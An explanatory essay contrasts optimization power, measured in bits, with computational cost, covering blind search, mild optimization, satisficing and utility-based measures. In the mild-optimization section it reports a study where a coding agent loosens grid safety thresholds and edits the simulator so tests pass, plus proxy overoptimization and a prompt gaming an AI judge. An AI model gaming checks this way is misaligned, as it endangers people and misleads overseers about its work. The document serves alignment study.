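# Optimization power and computational cost as separate measures of an agent

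## What is the difference between optimizing strongly and computing a lot?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that picks actions to bring about some results and avoid others, such as a chess program, a person or a company. Two quantities describe how hard an agent pushes toward the results it prefers. Its *optimization power* measures the results by how unlikely an outcome this good would have been if the agent had been absent or had done nothing special. Its *computational cost* measures the internal process by the steps, memory, samples, time, energy or money the agent used to choose and act. People often assume that a lot of one means a lot of the other, and several proposals for keeping AI systems from pursuing their goals too hard depend on whether that is true.

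To measure optimization power, an observer has to know the outcome, the agent's *preference ordering* (its ranking of possible outcomes from worse to better), and a *baseline distribution* (the probabilities those outcomes would have had without the agent's efforts). Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, used a Toyota Corolla to illustrate this. The car contains roughly $10^{29}$ atoms, and almost every other way of arranging them gives no vehicle at all. Even shuffling only the air conditioner's parts nearly always gives a car without working air conditioning. If the baseline treats all arrangements as equally likely, results at least as good as the Corolla make up a minute fraction of the total, and the smaller that fraction, the more optimization power the designers exerted. Each halving of the fraction adds one bit of optimization power, so hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about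 20 bits.

Computational cost can be measured without any of this apparatus. The electricity meter on a data center gives the same reading whether or not anyone knows what the programs are for. Conversely, a spectator who knows the rules of chess can see that a program keeps reaching won positions without knowing how many moves it looked at. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) draws a related distinction between two ways of analyzing an optimizer. An analyst can look from outside at how well its one actual course of action does in the world, or from inside at its list of options, its way of scoring them and its procedure for trying them. Both kinds of analysis are useful for a chess program, since it plays a real game against an opponent and also searches through possible moves.

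Even people who know the subject easily confuse the two quantities. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which restates the measure, a reader admitted to "thinking sloppily about power vs effort for years". In this reader's account, power is what someone sees if they live among other minds and don't care how those minds search. Effort is closer to computational complexity, the study of how many steps a problem takes, where the choice of searcher matters a great deal. The reader added that people also call effort "pressure", as in "applying optimization pressure". But two other commenters on the same post use "optimization pressure" to mean power, measured in bits. The phrase is common in writing on AI safety, and it is often unclear which quantity an author means.

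### Blind search

There is one method for which power and cost really do rise together, and it is probably the method most people picture. Suppose an agent draws candidates at random from the baseline, checks each one, and stops at the first that is good enough. This is *blind search*. If a single draw succeeds with probability $p$, the average number of draws $E$ has to satisfy

$$E = 1 + (1-p)E,$$

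because the agent always makes one draw and, with probability $1-p$, is then back where it started. Solving gives $E = 1/p$. A target worth $k$ bits has $p = 2^{-k}$, so blind search needs $2^k$ draws on average to reach it, and every additional bit doubles the bill. At a million draws per second, 20 bits take about one second, 40 bits take nearly 13 days and 60 bits take more than 36,000 years.

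*The power of selection* (2022) shows that an agent limited to $n$ draws has a $1-(1-p)^n$ chance of getting at least one that is good enough, where $p$ is the chance that any single draw is good enough. With ten draws, the agent's chance is about 80% if 15% of draws are good enough, and about one in a hundred thousand if only one in a million is.

Hiring works this way too, according to *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021). An employer who wants somebody with above-median skill in mathematics is asking for one bit and has to test about two people. Someone in the top thirty-second of writers costs 5 bits, or about 32 tests, and a one-in-a-million specialist costs 20. With around ten billion people on Earth, an employer who tested literally everyone would get 33 or 34 bits and no more. (Skills correlate, so a long list of requirements comes to somewhat fewer bits than a simple sum suggests.)

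The essay's main point, though, is that you can also get a skilled colleague by training one. Training someone in two independent skills takes the time for one plus the time for the other, so training time grows roughly linearly with the number of skills, while the time needed to find someone who already has them all grows exponentially. The target is equally rare in both cases, so the exponential growth comes from the method. The expectation that strong optimization must take a lot of computation is correct for blind search, but people also apply it to agents that don't search blindly.

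Once the two quantities come apart, all four combinations are possible, and none of them is exotic:

| | Cheap | Expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** (1 bit) | Turning a coin so that it lies heads up | Spending a month on research to pick the better of two similar apartments |
| **Strong** (about 48 bits) | Typing in a random eight-character password that a friend has passed on | Finding the same password by trying one string after another |

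The 48 bits assume an eight-character password made of letters and digits, which has $62^8$, or about 218 trillion, possibilities. Both entries in the bottom row end with the same account open, so they show the same optimization power against a baseline of random typing. However, one takes a few seconds, while the other takes around a hundred trillion guesses on average.

Commenters under *Measuring Optimization Power* had already given more colorful examples. One imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so gains vastly more optimization power than Einstein, without any mental effort. Another imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star) to power an endless check that the coin is gone. It still scores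 slightly less than one bit, because the coin had a roughly even chance of not landing heads anyway.

### Mild optimization

The coin-guarding AI exaggerates a problem that worries people who design agents. They would like an agent to do a task adequately and then stop. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the standard example: someone asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink, and it paints one car pink and stops. It does not cover the galaxies with pink cars, and it has no drive to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. Mild optimization is also called "soft optimization" and, less seriously, "optimehzation".

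Designers might want an agent that tries less hard, mostly because they can't write down everything they care about. They give the agent a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that approximates what they want, and a strong optimizer finds the places where the approximation fails. In the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Jessica Taylor gives the example of an agent that has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash.

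Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a more complicated case. A coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. It now has an excellent score, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random in its place would do little harm, because it would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

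A 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, recounted in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), also supports the general pattern. They optimized language-model answers against a learned proxy score while tracking a separate "gold" score. They used both reinforcement learning and a blind search that drew a fixed number of answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score improved, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score came from another model standing in for human judges, so the exact curves may not carry over to real preferences. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's answers had moved from the original model's, not how many computing steps the optimization took.

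More optimization doesn't always do damage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy equal to true quality plus a constant ranks every answer correctly, so selecting harder on it can't systematically make things worse. A small departure from the baseline can also do damage, because an exploit may be close by. In one production system that Wahi describes, a prompt change raised an AI judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had picked up vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

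The case for mildness, then, is that it protects against flaws nobody has found yet. This matters because tests at low power may not reveal the worst flaws. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail and suggests that they set in at roughly successive levels of optimization power, with deliberate gaming by other agents coming last. A proxy can therefore look fine through years of use by weak optimizers. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information about the designer's wishes a proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy within that limit, optimized with the right limited amount of pressure, does better than the best policy chosen without any such information. The result assumes that, among the policies tied for best without that information, some turn out better than others. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy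 and amount of pressure exist, but it gives no method for finding them.

A *low-impact* agent tries to change as little as possible apart from its task, but it isn't necessarily a mild optimizer. It may try as hard as it can to drive its measured side effects to exactly zero, searching through strange plans for one that reduces them slightly more. If the impact measure has a subtle flaw, that search tends to find it. Arbital treats the two properties as complementary, meaning that the agent should keep its impact fairly low, in a way that is itself good enough.

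An agent can still optimize strongly when it is designed for *satisficing*, a term from economics for settling on an option that is good enough. One version gives the agent a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so further pink cars add nothing. But the agent is never quite certain of success, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success has a higher expected score than one with a 0.999 chance. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it slightly more probable that at least one car is pink, that plan has the highest expected score.

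A better version lets the agent accept any plan whose expected score passes a threshold, say 0.95. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent with a target of nine paperclips, which is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. This rule permits mild behavior, since painting the car and stopping would pass. But the agent can also accept a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success, whatever it does to the galaxies, and may also accept a plan to build a maximizer and hand it the job. The threshold doesn't ensure mildness because it sets a minimum for how well the agent must do without limiting how far it goes.

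### What to charge for

One natural way to impose a maximum is to subtract something from the agent's score for every unit of optimizing it does. Designers then have to decide what a unit is. A penalty on computation would discourage the program that guesses passwords by the trillion but hardly affect the person who already knows the password. A penalty on bits would be the same for both, and would be small for the month of apartment research.

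Proposals in the literature don't always make clear whether they would limit optimization or computation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses agents that optimize "less strongly" while they run. The intuition is that discovering how to exploit a flawed reward takes more "optimization pressure" than discovering the desired behavior. The paper doubts that the approach is worthwhile, because it would restrict all of the agent's planning and execution. That objection reads most naturally as one about restricted computation. But the paper cites Taylor for the idea, and Taylor's proposal limits how far an agent's choices depart from a baseline. An agent could in principle respect that limit while computing a lot. The intuition is ambiguous in the same way. A harmful plan might be harder to find than the intended one, or it might only be less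 likely under the baseline, and an agent with a good shortcut could reach an unlikely plan with very little computation. This leaves open which of the two quantities a penalty has to measure to make an agent mild.

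## How is optimization power counted in bits, and what does the count leave out?

To score an outcome $x$ by Yudkowsky's 2008 measure, an observer adds up the probabilities that the baseline distribution $p$ gives to $x$ and to every other outcome that ranks at least as high, then takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the total:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y),$$

where $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, give the example of an agent that achieves the second-best outcome out of eight. If all eight are equally likely, the chance of doing at least this well without the agent is 2/8, or 1/4, so the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimization power. The best outcome would score 3 bits. The worst would score 0, because something at least that good was certain to happen anyway.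 The one-in-a-million target mentioned earlier comes to 19.9 bits.

The ranking can contain ties. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, gives the example of flipping three coins to get as many heads as possible. Three heads occurs in one of the eight possible sequences and scores 3 bits. Two heads scores 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences have at least two heads, and one head scores about 0.19 bits. One reason to use a logarithm is that the scores of independent results then add up. A one-in-four result (2 bits) and an unrelated one-in-eight result (3 bits) are together a one-in-32 result (5 bits).

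Doing nothing scores above zero on average. Someone who accepts whichever of the eight outcomes comes up will average about 1.1 bits. Altair notices a version of this problem (a random state has an even chance of beating the median, which is worth one bit) and prefers a measure that subtracts the starting state's score from the final state's. A system that stays where it was then gets zero, and one that slides down the ranking gets a negative number.

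Agents usually choose actions without knowing exactly what will follow. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore score an action by averaging over its possible outcomes. If $p_a(x)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $x$, then

$$\mathrm{OP}(a) = \sum_x p_a(x)\,\mathrm{OP}(x).$$

With eight equally likely outcomes, an action that leads to the best outcome half the time (3 bits) and to the fourth best the other half (1 bit) scores an average of 2 bits, the same as an action that always leads to the second best.

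None of these formulas contains a term for computation. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected in 2008 that the metric doesn't include the number of trials. In the comments on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one participant objected that exhaustive search (trying every option in turn) would get the maximum score. Another replied that the measure already includes resources indirectly, because an AI that somebody will smash in a year, and that spends the year on an unfinished exhaustive search, achieves nothing and scores nothing. Both have a point. The score is for a particular system, with its code, hardware, power supply and deadline, so a shortage of computation can lower it. But the score for a given outcome doesn't depend on how many steps the system used, which is why knowing a password and guessing it received equal scores earlier.

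Another commenter on Armstrong's post made the problem vivid with two puzzles. In one, the solver gets numbers $x$ and $z$ and has to find the $y$ for which $x + y = z$. In the other, the solver gets a logical formula and has to find settings of its true-or-false variables that make the formula true. Suppose that $y$ has 1,000 binary digits, and that the formula has 1,000 variables and exactly one solution. A random guess then succeeds with probability $2^{-1000}$ in both cases, so solving either puzzle takes 1,000 bits of optimization power. A pocket calculator can do the subtraction. For the formula, nobody knows a method whose running time is guaranteed to grow no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. (One fix is to divide by a resource: *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) would keep the name "optimization power" for bits per unit of time.)

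### Rank, narrowing and worth

People call an agent a strong optimizer when its outcomes rank high, when it makes a very specific thing happen, or when it achieves something of great value. Yudkowsky's formula measures only rank, so "rank bits" is a convenient name for its results.

The standard measure of narrowing is KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler). It compares the agent's distribution over outcomes, $p_a$, with the baseline:

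$$D(p_a \,\|\, p) = \sum_x p_a(x) \log_2 \frac{p_a(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The result is zero if the agent leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the agent concentrates probability on outcomes that the baseline makes unlikely. The formula doesn't use the ranking. Some methods of training language models penalize this quantity.

Imagine 1,024 equally likely outcomes and an agent that always produces the 512th best. Half of the outcomes are at least as good, so the agent gets 1 rank bit. But it has turned a 1-in-1,024 event into a certainty, which is 10 bits of KL divergence. Other ways of behaving on the same 1,024 outcomes pull the two numbers apart in other ways:

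| What the agent does | Average rank bits | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces the best outcome | 10 | 10 |
| Always produces the 512th best | 1 | 10 |
| Always produces the worst | 0 | 10 |
| Picks at random from the top 512 | about 2.4 | 1 |
| Leaves everything to chance | about 1.4 | 0 |

A guaranteed number of rank bits still sets a lower bound on KL divergence. If an agent always scores at least $k$ rank bits, all of its probability lies on outcomes whose total baseline probability is at most $2^{-k}$, and concentrating probability on a set that small takes at least $k$ bits of KL divergence. Choosing from the set in proportion to the baseline gives the minimum KL divergence for that set, as with the random choice from the top 512. Narrowing the choice further adds KL divergence, but whether it also adds rank bits depends on which outcomes the agent favors.

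The count also leaves out how much an outcome matters. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, with no information about which way it is set. Forcing it to the "saved" position takes one bit of optimization, as does making sure that a coin lands heads.

Armstrong gives the opposite case of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. This AI, in Armstrong's words, "is not one to fear". Some commenters thought this was a complaint about the problem, not the measure. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can't add more than 0.01. On this view the agent is very good at optimizing, but there is little for it to gain. That seems right as a defense of the formula, but it also means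 that nobody can tell from the bits alone how much good or harm an agent will do.

Counting bits by rank leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, which matters most when outcomes are uncertain. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) compares two agents. The first gets the best outcome half the time and the third best the other half. The second gets the second best outcome 99% of the time and the fourth best 1% of the time. The ranking doesn't determine which agent does better. You'd want the first if the best outcome is a cure for cancer and the rest are small cash prizes, but the second if the top two outcomes are almost identical and the third is a disaster. Averaging the bits favors the first agent in both cases (by about 2.2 bits to 1.99, with eight equally likely outcomes).

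To tell the cases apart, an observer needs a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for its worth to the agent. Altair thinks this is more than a theory of optimization requires. An observer needs only an ordering of heights to describe a ball rolling steadily down into a crater as optimizing. Utilities become necessary when an agent has to choose between gambles. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* replies that nearly every interesting environment is uncertain in practice, so anyone measuring a real agent needs utilities anyway.

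### Dependence on the baseline

In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. The first produces the world that is best by the agent's own preferences, and the second produces a taco. The commenter argued that, by Yudkowsky's measure, pressing the first button shows vastly more optimization power than pressing the second.

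The score depends on the baseline. If the baseline spreads probability over all the ways the world could be, the best possible world is extremely improbable and its score is very high. If the baseline is somebody pressing one of the two buttons at random, the best world has a probability of one half and scores 1 bit, while the taco scores 0. Here, whoever installed the buttons did nearly all the optimizing. The commenter considered this second baseline but found it unsatisfying. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and a baseline that reflects this has to contain most of what there is to know about how hard things are. The commenter thinks that working out the default distribution is basically the entire problem.

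Altair's example of a rocket carrying samples home from another planet shows how much the bit count depends on the observer's choice of baseline. An observer who knows nothing could treat every position in the space around both planets as equally likely. One who knows how much fuel is on board could consider only the outcomes that release that amount of energy, and one who also knows the launch site could narrow these to orbits passing through it. The same landing counts for fewer bits as the observer builds more knowledge into the baseline. Altair accepts this and says that there isn't always a clear, objective way to measure optimization.

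The score depends even on how many outcomes are listed. A program that has to print the smallest number it can will print 0. If the baseline treats all ten-digit strings as equally likely, this scores about 33 bits. With twenty-digit strings it scores about 66, although the task is no harder. Counting every outcome equally can distort the score even more. If the list contained the actual world and a huge number of worlds in which the laws of physics break in different ways, anything that "prefers" the laws of physics to hold would look like a very strong optimizer. A commenter who raised this case concluded that the baseline has to reflect what would have happened otherwise.

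People also use baselines without noticing. Yudkowsky points out that people judging a solution tend to treat obvious answers as likely from the start, because those answers come to mind without apparent effort. They may then give no credit to a solution that no chimpanzee could find. Yudkowsky thinks people in 2008 said there had been no progress in AI partly because they were comparing programs with what a person finds obvious rather than with random noise.

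Garrett Baker raised a more fundamental objection in the same 2023 discussion. The measure depends on how surprising an outcome is, and surprise depends on what the observer knows. Someone who understood an agent completely would know in advance where it would end up, so by this measure the agent might no longer count as an optimizer. It seems strange that an optimization algorithm should be less of an optimizer to you because you wrote it.

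Altair replied that the observer has to work out how surprising the outcome would be *if no optimizer were present*, and that learning more about the optimizer doesn't change this conditional surprise. Baker wasn't persuaded, and compared this to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "there is an atom here" predicts the world. Altair answered that the formula measures optimization rather than defining it. Optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and bits measure how much of it happened, as length measures an object's size.

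Another participant in the exchange gave a numerical example. Someone builds a robot to tidy a room. They believe the room would have a 1-in-2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so when the robot tidies it, the result scores 11 bits. Knowing exactly how the robot works doesn't change the score, but becoming surer that the room would have stayed untidy raises it. If the chance were one in a million, the same tidy room would score about 20 bits. Anyone who would rather not rely on an imagined alternative can run a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only once.

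I think this answers Baker's original objection, at least for the robot, since an experimenter can lift a robot out of a room. It is much less clear how to remove an agent that has already shaped its surroundings, such as a company or a government. Whoever builds the baseline has to delete the agent and keep everything else fixed, so they must first decide where the agent ends. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there are usually many reasonable places to draw this boundary. One of their examples, from the physicist Niels Bohr, is a person holding a stick, where the stick may or may not count as part of the person. They conclude that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference that the observer chooses. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

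The choice of ranking raises a similar problem. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the description "wants the room at 20 degrees". Similarly, someone could flip a coin 30 times, write down the result, and claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence, which would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky's test is whether assuming a mind shortens the full description of events. It doesn't here, because describing the supposed preference takes about as many bits as describing the sequence. A mind that wanted all heads would pass more easily, since "all heads" is short, although "the coin always lands heads" is just as short and doesn't mention a mind.

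A high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the formula to the p-values used in statistics, which also add up the probability of everything at least as extreme as the result. If every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

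### Measures that include utility

Rank bits don't measure how much outcomes are worth, so MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to put utility into the formula. But utility functions have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying every utility by ten, or adding five to all of them, leaves the agent's choices the same, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the weather the same. A good measure shouldn't change under these operations either.

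They first measured every utility from the worst outcome upward. Rank bits depend on the share of baseline *probability* that lies on outcomes at least this good. The new version used the share of baseline *expected utility* instead. But then the score depends on what the worst outcome is, even if that outcome can't happen. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 4 and 8. Getting the best one scores about 0.58 bits. Now add to the list an imaginary outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero. The score for the same achievement jumps to about 1.58 bits. (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that such an addition can push the score arbitrarily low. By their formula it pushes the score up toward the ordinary rank bits, but the sensitivity they object to is real.)

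Another proposal, by John Wentworth, turns a utility function into a probability distribution by giving each outcome a probability proportional to $2^{u(x)}$. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome under this distribution. Each bit saved is exactly one extra unit of expected utility, so the count depends on how the utilities are scaled, and doubling them all doubles the bits saved.

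Three months later the two researchers stated what they wanted more carefully. The measure should take the baseline, the agent's distribution over outcomes and the utility function, and it should meet six requirements:

1. Small changes in any of these inputs make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
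4. If the agent leaves expected utility where the baseline had it, the score is zero.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its score is the average of the scores for the two actions, with the matching weights for a biased coin.

Each one sounds reasonable. They then proved that a measure meets all six only if it is expected utility on a new scale, with the zero at the baseline's expected utility. A simple example is

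$$\frac{E_{p_a}[u] - E_p[u]}{u(x_1) - u(x_2)},$$

where $E$ stands for an expected value and the unit is the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, $x_1$ being the better one.

The proof starts from the coin-toss requirement, which forces the measure to be an average of scores for individual outcomes. Because more expected utility must mean a higher score, those scores must rank all gambles exactly as the utility function does. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two functions that rank all gambles identically can differ only in their zero and unit, and requirement 4 fixes the zero.

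This was disappointing because the project had aimed to find something like Shannon's measure of information, which revealed facts that were hard to see from probabilities alone. A rescaled expected utility gives no insight beyond expected utility itself. The theorem leaves a small gap, since the unit could depend on the baseline and the utilities in some complicated and interesting way. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel treat the result as moderately strong evidence that one of the requirements must be dropped.

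Rank bits already break several of them. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Always getting the middle one has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. Getting the worst half the time and the best half the time has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. An agent that maximized its bits would therefore choose the gamble, even though its own utility function ranks the gamble lower.

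This may not count against rank bits. Suppose someone can either take a menial job or pull off a difficult robbery that brings in less money. The robbery should perhaps score higher if optimization power measures how hard a result is to achieve, but the job should score higher if it measures how well the agent serves its goals. The fourth and fifth requirements assume the second view.

A more recent measure for language models has the same form as the theorem's formula. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a model on a scale from 0, for random behavior, to 1, for the best performance its capabilities allow. A model that measures blocks badly won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its measurements allow. The scale is therefore useful for finding out how fully a model uses its capabilities toward a goal, but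 unsuitable for comparing how much two models achieve, because a score of 1 stands for a different level of performance in each model.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up the coin-toss requirement and keeps the other five. It starts from a measure of disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the world from the baseline regardless of whether the change is good. The agent's optimization is then the *least* disturbance that would have been enough to do as well as it did. With KL divergence as the disturbance, this is

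$$\min_{p'} \, D(p \,\|\, p') \quad \text{over all } p' \text{ with } E_{p'}[u] \ge E_{p_a}[u].$$

The agent that always produces the 512th best of 1,024 outcomes causes 10 bits of KL divergence. If each step up the ranking is worth one unit of utility, its outcome is only half a unit better than the baseline average. A slight shift in probability toward better outcomes would have raised expected utility just as much, so the agent scores only about two millionths of a bit on Garrabrant's measure. If an agent lowers expected utility, the measure is negative, and its size is the smallest KL divergence that would bring expected utility back to the baseline.

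The formula puts the baseline first in the KL divergence, the reverse of the order used earlier for the 1,024 outcomes. In this order, guaranteeing the very best outcome takes infinite disturbance because it removes every other possibility, whereas putting the agent's distribution first makes the disturbance exactly the outcome's rank bits, which is 1 bit for Yudkowsky's switch. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel mention that other measures of disturbance would fit the same definition. Whichever one is used, the measure scores whole distributions, so it can't be built up from scores for individual outcomes.

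*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent by how much better an observer can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. Converted into bits, the score is 1 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese, about 0.28 for one that goes to it 80% of the time, and 0 for one that moves at random. Rescaling the utilities does not change the score. Tasks with more decisions allow higher scores because they give the mouse more chances to show its goal.

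Higher expected utility doesn't always mean a higher score on this measure. A mouse that *always* runs away from the cheese also gets 1 bit, because its behavior is just as far from chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could fix this by adding a minus sign to the score for worse-than-random behavior. They also prove that an agent scores zero for any goal it can't affect, such as finding cheese in a grid that has none. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses that case and argues that a measure should distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. A mouse searching an empty grid for cheese may behave exactly like one that is just wandering.

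## How can strong optimization be cheap?

Blind search needs twice as much computation for each extra bit, yet people and machines routinely hit targets of 60, 1,000 or even ten million bits with little computation. Sometimes the problem has a regularity that lets them rule out huge numbers of candidates without examining any of them. Sometimes somebody has already done the heavy computation, and the agent only has to use the result. Most capable agents rely on both regularities and earlier computation.

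### Structure in the problem

Sorting a list is about the simplest case. Twenty different items can be arranged in $20!$ orders, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, and only one runs from smallest to largest. If the baseline makes every order equally likely, sorting the list takes $\log_2 20!$, or about 61 bits of optimization power. Shuffling the items repeatedly until they were in order would take about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ shuffles on average, or 77,000 years at a million shuffles per second.

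*Merge sort*, a standard sorting method, needs at most 69 comparisons to sort 20 items. It keeps splitting the list in half until every piece is a single item, then joins the pieces back together in order. To join two sorted piles, it compares their front items, moves the smaller one to a new pile, and repeats. Each comparison places one item and the last item needs none, so joining piles that hold $m$ items between them takes at most $m-1$ comparisons. The final join takes up to 19. The two joins that produce groups of ten take up to 9 each, and the four that produce groups of five take up to 4 each. Sorting the pair and the trio that go into each group of five also takes up to 4 comparisons per group. The total is $19 + 18 + 16 + 16 = 69$.

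This works because one comparison can rule out many orders at once. If A is smaller than B, half of the $20!$ orders are wrong, and merge sort never has to check them. Results also combine, so if A comes before B and B before C, there is no need to compare A with C. A failed shuffle rules out only one order, and shuffling keeps no record of which one. The difference grows with longer lists. Sorting a thousand items takes about 8,529 bits of optimization, and merge sort needs at most 8,977 comparisons, roughly one per bit.

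Feedback from near misses can have the same effect. Guessing the eight-character password from earlier (48 bits) took around a hundred trillion attempts on average, because the login page only accepts or rejects. Suppose a faulty page also showed how many characters were right. A thief could then change one character at a time, see whether the count went up or down, and get in after fewer than 500 attempts. The thief still exerts 48 bits of optimization, because the password is as rare as before.

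### The string and the song

A commenter named Toby raised this problem under Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), with two tasks that both require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so hitting the target counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the output must be an MP3 file that plays as a nice-sounding song, which would last a little over a minute at a common quality setting. Toby described the second target as millions of times wider, which would lower the score by only twenty-odd bits. The target is probably far wider than that, because many details of a song can vary.

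The string scores higher than the song in bits of optimization, but a few lines of code can print it, while composing the song takes far more time, memory and skill. Toby's intuition was that producing the song takes more intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied that the string is another answer that seems obvious, because a very short program that prints it comes to the reader's mind at once. A mind too dull to see the pattern might have to labor over every bit, and the same mind might find it very easy to sing MP3s. Yudkowsky then imagined someone trying random strings on a black box, a tester that gives a verdict without showing how it works. Under those conditions the string really would be harder than the song. (Yudkowsky called it the "alternating-bits problem", which is a slip, but there are also exactly two alternating strings, so the count comes out the same.)

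A further comment objected that this changes the task. If the box outputs only "good" or "bad", the narrower target is harder to hit. But if it grades each attempt on a scale and the solver can learn from the grades, the string is still much easier to find than the song.

For example, suppose the box reports how many neighboring pairs of bits in the string differ. Flipping every bit from some position onward changes only the pair at the boundary. A solver can go through the string from left to right, try that flip at each position, and keep it whenever the count drops. After at most 9,999,999 tests, no pair differs. Random guessing would need about $2^{9,999,999}$ tests. A grade for how pleasant a song sounds is much less useful, because it doesn't break up into ten million parts that the solver can fix one by one.

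Yudkowsky's black box is also a smaller obstacle than the argument implies, even if it only answers yes or no, because the argument assumes random guesses. A solver who tried outputs in order of how short a program could print them would reach "all zeros" almost at once. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in his reply when he points out that the winning program appears very early in the ordering of possible programs. Finding the string therefore takes little computation if the solver favors simple guesses, though the search is hopeless otherwise.

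The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning grades to candidates, as long as none tests the same candidate twice. A method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others. Strong optimization with little computation therefore requires a method that suits the problem, and neither the method nor the problem alone determines how much computation is needed.

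In the post, Yudkowsky suggests asking instead how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches a given space, but even this question has no absolute answer. If a smooth slope leads toward good solutions, natural selection moves along it slowly through small variations, while a human can calculate the slope and how it changes, then jump ahead. Yudkowsky asks which of the two shows how easy the space inherently is to search, and treats random selection as the only fixed point of comparison.

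### What a better algorithm changes

The commenter who set the two 1,000-bit puzzles under *How to measure optimisation power*, a subtraction and a logical formula, complained that the measure puts bc, a basic calculator program, level with a device that could solve every problem in NP. (NP is the class of problems for which it's quick to *check* a proposed solution, whether or not it's quick to find one.)

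The difference comes from how the parts of each answer depend on one another. In subtraction, the solver works from right to left, and each digit depends only on the digits in its own column and whether the previous column needed to borrow. A thousand small steps are enough. In the formula, every variable can appear in many conditions, and a value that satisfies one may break another. The solver may not discover an early mistake until hundreds of choices later.

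The best-studied version of the formula puzzle is *3-SAT*. Each condition, or *clause*, lists three requirements and is satisfied if at least one of them holds, such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $d$ is true". The solver must satisfy every clause. Trying every setting of 1,000 variables takes up to $2^{1000}$ attempts. A simple improvement is to branch on one unsatisfied clause at a time. Three variables have eight settings, and a clause rules out one of them, so this leaves at most seven cases for every three variables, or about $7^{1000/3} \approx 2^{936}$ in total.

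Decades of work brought the figure much lower. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gives the record as of August 2026 as a randomized method whose running time grows like $1.307^n$ for $n$ variables. For 1,000 variables that is roughly $2^{386}$ steps, which is still hopeless in practice, but the number of steps doubles only about once for every 2.6 bits, compared with once for every bit in blind search. These figures are for the worst case, and practical programs often solve large formulas quickly because the formulas people write have extra structure.

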